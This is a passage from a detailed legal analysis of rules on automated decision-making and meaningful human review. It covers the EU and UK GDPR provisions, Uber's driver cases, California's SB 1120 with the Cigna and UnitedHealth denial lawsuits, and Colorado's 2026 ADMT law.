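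If software suspends a driver on Friday night and an employee reads the file on Monday, a human decides whether the suspension continues, but no human decided that the driver should lose the weekend's work. The regulator treated the brief suspension as a separate decision, which seems right for people who live on daily earnings. A ten-minute suspension would be harder to call significant. The appeal may clarify which brief suspensions are significant, and until then the finding carries less authority than the 2023 judgments.

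Another Dutch case, a class action from 2026, concerns decisions made without human reviewers. The foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches Article 22 when its system sets the driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the offer. No platform could have an employee consider every ride quickly enough for passengers, so Uber can hardly rely on human involvement. Its best argument is probably that the automation is necessary for its contract with the driver, which is the exception that the Digital Omnibus would loosen.

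### The UK definition

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive, so the old article still governs a deactivation that happened in 2025.

Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one, which restates the old test. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing the human involvement to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Uber's fraud flags and ratings both evaluate drivers automatically, so their use calls for a closer look at what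 the reviewer did.

The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A "confirm" button, or an opportunity that nobody uses, is therefore enough to take a decision out of the rule. Parliament's more demanding wording for companies and most public authorities thus appears deliberate.

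### From a ban to permission with safeguards

The bigger change is that solely automated decisions are now generally lawful in the UK, provided that the organisation gives the person certain safeguards and has a legal basis for using the data, which it always needs. Under the EU's Article 22, such a decision is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

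As a result, a company may rely on its "legitimate interests", meaning its own purposes weighed against the interests of the people affected. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) describes this as a main difference from the EU. The law firm adds that Uber's process might still have been unlawful in the UK, because the safeguards would have applied there too.

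Article 22C requires organisations to inform people about solely automated decisions taken about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rights are most of the protection in the UK, whereas in the EU they add to a ban.

The reform keeps the old approach for sensitive data. Article 22B bars solely automated processing for significant decisions based even partly on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless one of two conditions applies. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and also meets a test of substantial public interest. The reform would therefore change little for the health insurer's agent in the earlier example.

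Article 22B also bars organisations from taking solely automated significant decisions when they rely on "recognised legitimate interests". The 2025 Act created this basis, a set of approved purposes for which an organisation can use data without weighing them against the person's interests. Preventing crime is one of these purposes, so a platform cannot rely on this basis to make significant decisions about suspected fraud by software alone.

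Police and prosecutors have parallel rules, except that they may withhold the safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review happens without a request from the person, who may never learn of the decision.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, decide by regulation which cases count as meaningful human involvement and which effects count as similarly significant. The minister can also add safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use the power to declare that a single click never counts as meaningful involvement, or that review by two people who follow a protocol always does. The second rule would recognise Uber's process as meaningful human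 involvement, which the Amsterdam judges refused to do.

### The argument over the change

The government described the reform as a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*. High Speed Training's *The Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA) 2025 Summary* says the government's stated aims for the whole Act included clearer duties for organisations, economic growth, better public services and more trust in the use of data. Some lawyers doubt that businesses needed the reform. Chambers and Partners' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* remarks that companies had long lobbied for automated decisions, often without realising that these were already legal, with human oversight required in some circumstances.

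Critics who briefed Parliament on the bill objected that it would let computers make significant decisions with no human involved. They conceded that human involvement was not a complete solution, but said it worked as a safety net. They pointed to the Department for Work and Pensions, which cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses automated tools to detect benefit fraud. If the law no longer requires a human, the department could remove that safeguard and offer claimants a review afterwards, which people on benefits may be the least likely to request.

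The Uber ruling suggests that the earlier protection was already incomplete, because a ban can lead companies to add people to the process who change nothing. Under the UK's approach, a company whose staff only confirm what the software proposes has less reason to hide it, since it can say so, provide the safeguards and stay within the law. But this argument works only if companies do admit it, and a person who has lost an income needs a wrong decision corrected quickly, whether or not it counts as automated. For benefits in particular, the critics seem to have the better case, since a wrongly stopped payment does harm before any review begins.

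### What the ICO expects of reviewers

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final guidance was due in the summer, and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, would probably not take effect before 2027. The code had still not been issued by November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

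The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the main criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). A person's involvement is meaningful if they review the decision while they can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. They should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system does not count, as Huq also argued, and neither does typing in the data.

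In the ICO's example of adequate human involvement, a clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The system supplies all the facts, and the manager does not have to investigate further. On its face, this is a lower standard than the Amsterdam court's, though a warning for lateness is also easier to check than a finding of fraud and does less harm if it is wrong.

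The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on recruitment, gives a harder example. An employer uses a tool that rates applicants red, amber or green, and trains the hiring manager to review them all. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though a human clicked on each. As with the early filters in the previous section, other applicants, here the green ones, may well get a human decision.

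Most employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions, but many could not show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications to review. The ICO lets employers choose between properly involving a human for every candidate and accepting that they make automated decisions, with the required safeguards. It does not generally prefer the human route, which is consistent with the permissive law it has to apply.

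If an employer picks the second option, a person reviews the decision after it is made. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this "human intervention" from "human involvement" before the decision. The reviewer needs much the same authority and training in both cases. A reviewer who intervenes after the decision should also have the original data and consider any new evidence from the person affected. Organisations should record how the reviewer examined the decision and monitor the results, since frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty. They have one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if it is complex.

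### One click on "confirm"

Suppose a delivery company's software gives a courier a fraud score of 91 out of 100 because he often takes longer routes than the map's suggested ones. An employee sees his name, the score, the word "detours" and two buttons, "confirm" and "dismiss". She clicks "confirm" after six seconds, as she does for nearly all of the 300 flags she handles that day. The courier's account closes, and he receives an automatic notice stating that he has committed fraud.

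A court that followed the Amsterdam judges would almost certainly call the employee's review symbolic and the closure solely automated. She could have dismissed the flag, but she looked at nothing else, and nobody contacted the courier. Even Uber had two employees and a protocol, whereas this company had one employee click a button.

The company would then need one of the EU exceptions. It has no consent, and we assume that no statute authorises the closure, so it would have to show that the automated decision was necessary for the contract. If staff spent 15 minutes on each of the 300 daily flags, the work would take 75 hours a day, or about ten full-time employees. A large platform can afford that, so it would struggle to show that it had no effective alternative to automating the decision. Without an exception, the company broke the prohibition when it closed the account.

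UK law would probably classify the click in the same way. The employee had the power to decide otherwise but did not take the relevant data into account, and the score is profiling, which Article 22A treats as a reason to look more closely. The ICO's red candidates are almost the same case. But the UK company may take a solely automated decision. Route data are not a special category, so Article 22B would not stop it, as long as the company relies on ordinary legitimate interests and not on the recognised interest in preventing crime. If the software had used facial recognition to check who was riding, it would have processed biometric data to identify him, and the company would need his explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

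Under Article 22C, the UK company must explain the decision to the courier, including the part his routes played, and let him respond, contest the closure and have a human reconsider it. A company that regards the click as human involvement will probably have set up none of these safeguards, which puts it in breach of Article 22C.

If the employee had instead opened the route log, phoned the courier and heard about the roadworks on his usual street, she would have made the decision herself under either law, whatever she concluded. The courier would have given his side before losing the account, but he could not later demand the review that comes with an automated decision. If she had only clicked to approve the closure, a UK courier could demand that review, but Article 22C does not suspend the closure while he waits. He may go a month without earnings before he gets an answer, or up to three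 months if the company can call his case complex.

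## California's 2024 law on insurers' medical-necessity denials

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), also known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, bars health insurers from using software to refuse treatment on medical grounds and leaves that decision to licensed professionals. It took effect in January 2025. This rule is more direct than Article 22 and its UK successor, which require courts to ask, case by case, whether an employee did enough for a decision to count as human. The bill amended section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code, which governs health care service plans, and added almost identical wording to the Insurance Code for other health insurers.

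The law applies to utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether care is medically necessary and then approves, changes, delays or denies it. Insurers do this before treatment (prior authorization), during treatment, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. The surgeon's request for a back operation in the earlier example would go through prior authorization. Review can keep premiums from being spent on treatments that may not help, but each refusal also saves the insurer money and overrules the doctor who examined the patient.

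### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna, which insures about 18 million people in the United States, used a system called PxDx to check claims. The name is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Patients who sued the company allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that the system let Cigna's doctors deny hundreds or thousands of claims at a time when treatments did not match preset criteria.

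ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

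Cigna called the report misleading. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the company described PxDx as an industry-standard review, similar to what other insurers and the federal Medicare agency have done for years. It also argued that three of the plaintiffs had not been denied through PxDx. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

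The federal court in California narrowed the case on 31 March 2025, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025). It dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for benefits under their plans, and three plaintiffs' claims for other relief under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law. The other three could continue with those claims for other relief. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and its witnesses were to testify only once for this case and a parallel class action in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million members.

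### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The dispute about UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

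According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers wanted clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. That target would leave staff very little room to disagree with the algorithm. UnitedHealth's services arm, Optum, says the tool only helps providers and families anticipate what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

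The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. At those rates, out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients would have appealed and 18 would have won. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so these figures don't establish the "90% error rate" that many posts report. The 0.2% matters more for the design of a law, because a right to human review on request would have helped almost nobody here.

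Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023. According to the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Judge John Tunheim held that federal law preempted, or displaced, several of the state-law claims, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. If nH Predict made them instead, the company broke its contract. An insurer can thus bind itself by contract to have humans make a decision, even where state law cannot require it.

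UnitedHealth calls it a "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left that question for later. In March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The plaintiffs will also get records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who recommended when care should end, but not the tool's source code or the data behind it. The staff records may well be more useful to them, because they could show whether staff were free to recommend a different end date from the one the tool projected.

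Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and aimed to have the case ready for trial in December 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), dated 1 September, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence by a month and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. Elkins also let UnitedHealth amend its defence. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) indicates that the amendment concerns the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would require a court to second-guess premiums filed with a regulator. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September and no ruling on what role the tool played. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

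### Why an older rule was not enough

California already restricted who could refuse care before SB 1120. Under subdivision (e) of section 1367.01, "no individual" may deny or modify a request for authorization on grounds of medical necessity unless that individual is a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues. This wording restricts people, and it prevents an insurer from letting a claims clerk overrule a surgeon.

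The better reading of subdivision (e) is that it also stops software. The legislature would hardly have barred an unlicensed clerk and allowed an unlicensed program, and the reference to "the decision of the physician" implies that a person decides. On that reading, subdivision (e) implicitly reserved the decision to humans. But an insurer could argue that the prohibition doesn't cover a program because a program is not an "individual", and an insurer with a million requests a year has good reason to test that argument in court.

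Paragraph (k)(2), which SB 1120 added, removes the doubt by providing that an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional with the relevant competence may determine medical necessity. Unlike subdivision (e), the paragraph also covers delays, decisions that rest only "in part" on medical necessity, and reviews after treatment. Because it applies to any "other software tool", an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that its system is not an algorithm.

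The most important addition may be (k)(2), which requires the professional to reach the determination "by reviewing and considering" what the treating provider recommends, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Subdivision (e) requires a doctor to make the denial but doesn't specify what the doctor must look at, so Cigna could point out that licensed physicians had signed off its denials. Nobody can do the review that (k)(2) requires in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time, and it would be harder to judge whether a doctor had complied after spending 90 seconds on a file with the software's proposed denial at the top.

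Paragraph (k)(2) of section 1367.01 adds to California's medical licensing law because it applies whether or not an insurer's decision counts as practising medicine. The Medical Board of California (2026) explains that only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine in the state. A state advisory quoted in PPC Land's *California requires licensed physicians to supervise AI use in healthcare* adds that the law "does not allow delegation of the practice of medicine to AI". But an insurer can argue that deciding whether to pay for an operation is not practising medicine, and section 1367.01 specifies that it does not turn plans into health care providers.

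Summaries of the law often weaken it by adding the word "solely". Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) describes a ban on denials "based solely on" AI, and Word & Brown's *California Law Prohibits Using AI Claims* describes a ban on relying "solely" on it. The word appears in a different provision, about group data, but not in (k)(2), which requires the professional to make the determination. If (k)(2) did say "solely", the rule would resemble Article 22, and an insurer could avoid it by adding some human involvement.

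Software may still recommend a refusal, because a recommendation is not itself a denial. The law also requires that the tool not "supplant" providers' decisions. If a doctor agrees with nearly every proposed refusal, whether the doctor is making the decisions is a question of fact, as it was with Uber's review team in Kraków. A later section covers the evidence on how reviewers behave.

### Whether software may approve

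Section 1367.01 repeatedly lists approving, modifying, delaying and denying as the four possible outcomes. Paragraph (k)(2) bars software from only the last three, so the omission of approval looks deliberate. Subdivision (d) also allows "health plan personnel" to approve requests without requiring a licence, so there seems to be little reason to bar software from approving them.

The opposing argument relies on the next sentence of (k)(2), which reserves "a determination of medical necessity" to the professional. Approving an operation because the patient needs it is such a determination in ordinary language. But the sentence also refers to subdivision (e), which concerns only denials and modifications, and this favours the narrower reading.

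California's two health coverage regulators describe this requirement slightly differently. *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (Phillips, 2024), the Department of Managed Health Care's letter to the health care service plans it supervises, states that professionals must make denials, delays and modifications, but does not include approvals. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the broader wording about determinations without limiting it. Insurers under the Department of Insurance therefore have less assurance that automated approvals are lawful, although nothing suggests that the department objects to them.

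An approval must cover the whole request. If a surgeon requests an operation and two nights in hospital and the software approves the operation and one night, it has modified the request.

Automated approval also affects patients whose requests are not automatically approved. If an agent approves 700 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 300 to doctors, the doctors know that the agent did not approve those 300 and may start looking for reasons to refuse them. The law allows this sorting as long as a professional properly reviews each remaining case.

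### The tool's own "determination"

Paragraph (k)(2) allows only a professional to determine medical necessity. Paragraph (k)(1) seems at first to contradict this, because it requires a tool to base "its determination" on the patient's clinical history and circumstances, and not "solely on a group dataset". It is unclear what the tool would then determine.

Paragraph (k)(2) prevails over paragraph (k)(1). It opens with "Notwithstanding paragraph (1)", so a tool that meets every condition in (k)(1) still may not refuse care. The conditions then apply to whatever else the tool does. The California Department of Insurance's *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* (2026) are consistent with this reading, since they state the ban first and then apply the conditions to "other" uses in utilization review.

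Those other uses must involve medical necessity, because (k)(1) only covers tools whose function is based on it at least in part. That leaves approvals, and assessments that a professional then weighs. The department's guidance fits this reading when it refers to "decision support tools", though in places it also mentions the tool's "decision". The law's drafting is untidy, and the law firm Fenwick reasonably called the requirements "broad and somewhat vague" in *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

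The law's conditions on the tool matter even when a doctor makes the final decision. Suppose a California plan used a tool like nH Predict to estimate how long a patient should stay in a nursing facility. The tool would base its estimate on past patients, but it would need some facts about this patient to find comparable cases, so lawyers could dispute whether it relied "solely" on group data. If it ignored the fact that the patient lives alone up three flights of stairs, it would probably fail the separate requirement to consider individual circumstances. The doctor could correct the estimate only if they noticed the omission.

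### Delay and the two deadlines

A plan normally has five business days to decide on a request made before or during treatment. If waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life or health, it has at most 72 hours, or less where federal rules are stricter. Section 1367.01, which also contains the ban on software that "delays" care, treats a delay as a decision of its own, and the plan must notify the patient of it in writing within two business days, as it must for a denial. The ban therefore probably covers an agent that chooses to hold a request until a specialist can see it, but not a request that spends three days in an ordinary queue. The ban could also be read as a ban on missing the decision deadlines.

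When the plan cannot decide in time because it lacks information, needs an expert or has asked for another examination, it must tell the provider and the patient in writing what is missing and when a decision is likely. An agent can prepare this notice, but a professional should decide whether to send it if the reason for the delay is clinical.

An agent can also postpone care without missing any deadline, because the time limit starts only when the plan has received the information that it reasonably needs and has requested. If a surgeon's request arrives on a Monday with a complete file of scans and notes, the plan must decide by the following Monday. If the agent asks for records of earlier physiotherapy, the five days begin when those records arrive, perhaps a month later. Plans may request only information that is reasonably necessary, and whether physiotherapy records are necessary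 to judge a back operation is a clinical question. The statute does not settle whether a needless request counts as a forbidden delay. Since the patient waits either way, a careful plan would have clinicians write the list of required documents and not let the agent add to it.

Sorting requests by urgency carries the same risk. If an agent judges a patient's condition and puts his request in the five-day queue when he is losing feeling in his legs, he may wait a week for an answer the law entitled him to in three days. The agent can safely move a request into the faster queue, but a clinician should approve any move into the slower one.

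When a plan denies, delays or modifies care, its letter to the provider must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This makes it riskier for that professional to sign off on a decision without reviewing the case, because the provider can call and ask about it. An AI agent that drafts these letters should take the name from the record of who made the decision. If it inserts the medical director's name by default, the letter will be false whenever the director has not seen the case. The patient's letter must include the criteria used, the clinical reasons and instructions for filing a grievance.

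### Five acts sorted by the text

The following table applies these provisions to a plan regulated in California.

| What the software does | Relevant wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a missing record | Plans may request only reasonably necessary information; software may not "delay" | Allowed as a notice to staff; doubtful if the software itself holds up the request on clinical grounds |
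| Applies a plan exclusion | The ban covers decisions that rest on medical necessity, even "in part" | Allowed if the exclusion needs no clinical judgment |
| Approves the full request | Approval is missing from the acts that (k)(2) forbids | Probably allowed, subject to the conditions in (k)(1) |
| Shortens a stay | "Modify" | Reserved for a licensed professional |
| Denies on medical grounds | "Deny" | Reserved for a licensed professional |

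Exclusions are the hardest of these to classify. Some policies exclude whole categories of care or limit the number of visits a year. Software can refuse a 21st visit under a 20-visit limit because it only has to compare two numbers. Under an exclusion for cosmetic surgery, however, someone has to judge whether an operation on a scarred eyelid improves the patient's sight or only her appearance. That judgment involves medical necessity, at least in part, as do decisions under exclusions of experimental treatment. Whether a refusal required clinical knowledge therefore matters more than how it is labeled.

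PxDx shows that coding errors can be hard to separate from decisions about medical necessity. A mismatch between a procedure and a diagnosis may mean that someone typed the wrong code, which software can flag for correction. It may also mean that the insurer does not consider the procedure useful for that illness, and refusing payment for this reason is a decision about medical necessity.

Shortening a stay through inaction needs particular caution. If a nursing facility asks for ten more days and an agent lets the existing authorization expire on the date a model predicted, the patient loses the requested care without a formal denial. Section 1367.01 also forbids a plan to discontinue care under way until it has notified the treating provider and the provider has agreed to a suitable care plan.

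### Guidance and enforcement

Phillips's letter required plans to report by 21 March 2025 whether they or their contractors used such tools and in what capacity. Plans also had to affirm that only professionals would make adverse decisions. The law applies to managed-care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes, only to the extent that California obtains federal approvals, which it did not yet have in December 2024.

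The Department of Insurance links the law to federal anti-discrimination rules under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which require covered insurers to keep checking their tools for discrimination and to reduce the risk of it. The department also told insurers to file their review policies by 1 August 2026 and to describe their actual procedures instead of repeating the statute.

Either regulator can impose a penalty for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation by a health care service plan is a crime. Neither regulator seems to have publicised a penalty under the new paragraphs yet, and no court appears to have interpreted (k)(2). The filings alone would not reveal a doctor who approves refusals in seconds, since every insurer will promise a proper review in its written policy. To catch this, regulators would have to use their power to inspect the tools, and compare how long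 reviewers spent on each file with what was in it.

### Medicare Advantage

SB 1120 would not have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California, because he had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal health insurance for older people. Federal law overrides most state regulation of such plans, so Phillips told them that the new statutes did not apply to them unless her letter indicated otherwise.

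Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, tightened from January 2024. A plan must judge medical necessity from the individual's circumstances, including medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and clinical notes. If the first review suggests a full or partial denial, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case before the plan issues its decision. In February 2024 guidance, the agency said that plans may use algorithms to assist with decisions, but that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage.

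The Medicare rules let software do the first review but require a professional to review any denial before it is issued. California bars software from denying coverage and requires a professional to decide medical necessity. The difference is small if the Medicare reviewer looks at the case afresh, but larger if the reviewer only checks whether the software's denial is defensible.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023 and denied 3.2 million. Patients appealed only about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This does not prove that the tool caused the increase,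 since the company may have changed its policies and targets at the same time.

### Employer plans

Another federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), limits California's power over employer health coverage. It displaces state laws that relate to employee benefit plans but lets states continue to regulate insurance. SB 1120 therefore applies to a California insurer that sells a company a policy for its staff. Many large employers instead pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. ERISA prevents states from treating such a plan as an insurer, so the California ban generally doesn't protect its members.

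Two colleagues with the same injury and the same insurer's logo on their cards may thus have different rights, depending on who bears the cost of their care. Cigna, for example, sells insurance and also provides administrative services to some plans. An agent cannot tell from the medical file which law applies, so it needs to know how the plan is funded.

ERISA's claims rules do not require a doctor to make the initial denial. If a member appeals a denial that involved medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional with appropriate training. The rules therefore require a human expert only when a member appeals, much like Colorado's right to review. The surviving claims against Cigna test whether ERISA gives members more protection than this. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna's policies promised decisions by a medical director, much as UnitedHealth's coverage documents promised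 decisions by physicians.

### Other states

States that legislated after California use different wording for much the same purpose. Washington's SB 5395 forbids insurers and public employee plans to rely "solely" on AI to deny, delay or limit care during prior authorization, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. The law also requires a licensed or qualified health professional to make the final adverse determination, which brings it close to California's. Without this requirement, an insurer could comply by adding a token human reviewer.

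Arizona's 2025 law focuses on the doctor, requiring an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on recommendations from others. A medical director who signed 500 denials as a batch without reviewing each one would break this rule, whether the batch came from an AI agent or a spreadsheet.

Texas law goes further. It bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", but allows such systems for administrative support and fraud detection. In California, an AI agent may draft a refusal with reasons as long as a doctor then considers the case properly and makes the decision. Because of the word "partly", a Texas court might hold that such a draft was already part of the determination, especially if the doctor's final reasons repeat it.

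## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the 2026 law that replaced it

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower law. The new law applies to decisions that companies make on or after 1 January 2027.

Both Colorado laws let an automated system refuse someone and then give that person a way to seek human review. Neither reserves any decision for humans, whereas California does so for medical refusals. The two laws differ in how easily a company can decline to provide the review and in how much they require of the reviewer.

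### The 2024 Act's appeal

According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, the 2024 Act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the companies that use them ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI in "consequential decisions" on matters such as work, housing and credit.

If such a decision went against a consumer, the deployer had to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The only exception was when an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life or safety. A person can nearly always read a loan application, so companies could seldom have claimed that review was infeasible. But the Act did not define human review, so it might have been enough for an employee to look at the score and agree with it,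 even though the Amsterdam judges dismissed similar checks at Uber as symbolic.

### Why the 2024 Act fell

The legislature had postponed the Act to 30 June 2026, and businesses kept pressing for changes. A working group set up by the governor drafted a replacement. According to Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, the draft replaced detailed rules on how companies must govern their AI with requirements for notices, plain-language explanations, human review and record-keeping.

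Elon Musk's company xAI then sued over the Act in federal court on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened against the state within weeks, according to AI CERTs. On 27 April the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. The legislature passed the replacement on 12 May. The new law follows the working group's outline closely, which suggests that the lawsuit did more to speed up the repeal than to shape the replacement.

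The 2026 law dropped the general duty of reasonable care. It also dropped the duties to assess an AI system's impact, adopt a risk management policy and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general, as Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* notes. The new law only partly preserves the right to human review, although its supporters argue that it removes paperwork and leaves the consumer's rights intact. A company previously had to provide human review if it was technically feasible. It now has to do so only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so cost can be a reason to refuse. But the new law also defines what a proper review is.

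### Which decisions the new law covers

The law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is any technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output can be a score, a ranking, a recommendation, a prediction or other information. The definition does not mention AI, so a simple points formula can qualify. It excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

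A decision is consequential if it concerns a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven fields: education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Prices and other terms count if they are likely to restrict access materially. The definition excludes marketing, routine scheduling, customer service triage and fraud prevention. It also excludes communicating decisions, so the law doesn't cover an agent that only sends the refusal letter after an employee has decided.

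The law defines employment as only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. A delivery platform that treats its couriers as contractors could therefore argue that it may close a courier's account without giving him any of the rights in the law. It could also argue that its software was there to prevent fraud. The drivers who won their case in Amsterdam might well have lost under Colorado's law.

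Other exemptions narrow the law further. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurers' algorithms. It also exempts the non-employment decisions of most health plans and health care providers, which already come under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A Colorado patient whose health insurer refuses to cover a back operation therefore has no right to human review under this law, although insurance and health care are both on its list of fields. State and local governments seem to be outside the law as well. Mondaq (2026) reports that the Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, wrote in October that the law does not apply to them. In practice the law mostly concerns employers, lenders, landlords and private schools.

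### "Materially influence"

The duties apply only if the technology's output "materially influences" the decision. This means the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome. The law's examples of affecting the outcome include ranking, scoring, recommending and "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

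This is a much lower threshold than in the SCHUFA ruling, where the score had to play a determining role. It is also lower than in California's new rules for businesses, which cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

Suppose a property company in Denver has an AI agent rate rental applicants as low, medium or high risk, and it rates one woman high risk. The leasing manager sees the rating, reads her file, phones her last landlord and refuses her. If he would have refused her anyway, it is hard to say that the rating affected the outcome. But if the rating is why he phoned her landlord, which he did not do for other applicants, it altered how he decided. There is no way to check what he would have done without the rating.

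The law lets the attorney general settle such cases with presumptions, and the department proposed one in its interim draft rules of 6 October. According to Mondaq, the draft presumed material influence if the tool had produced something like a score or recommendation about the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed that output or it had screened what the decision-maker saw, and the decision was consistent with it. The leasing manager's refusal would meet all three conditions.

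The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the rating was only a trivial factor. Its case would be stronger if the manager had analysed substantial evidence himself and sometimes decided against the ratings, and weaker if a staff manual told him to treat them as authoritative. Even a conscientious employer might find the presumption difficult to rebut. According to The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October draft applied it to a tool that scores candidates for promotion even if the manager interviews everyone and reads their files.

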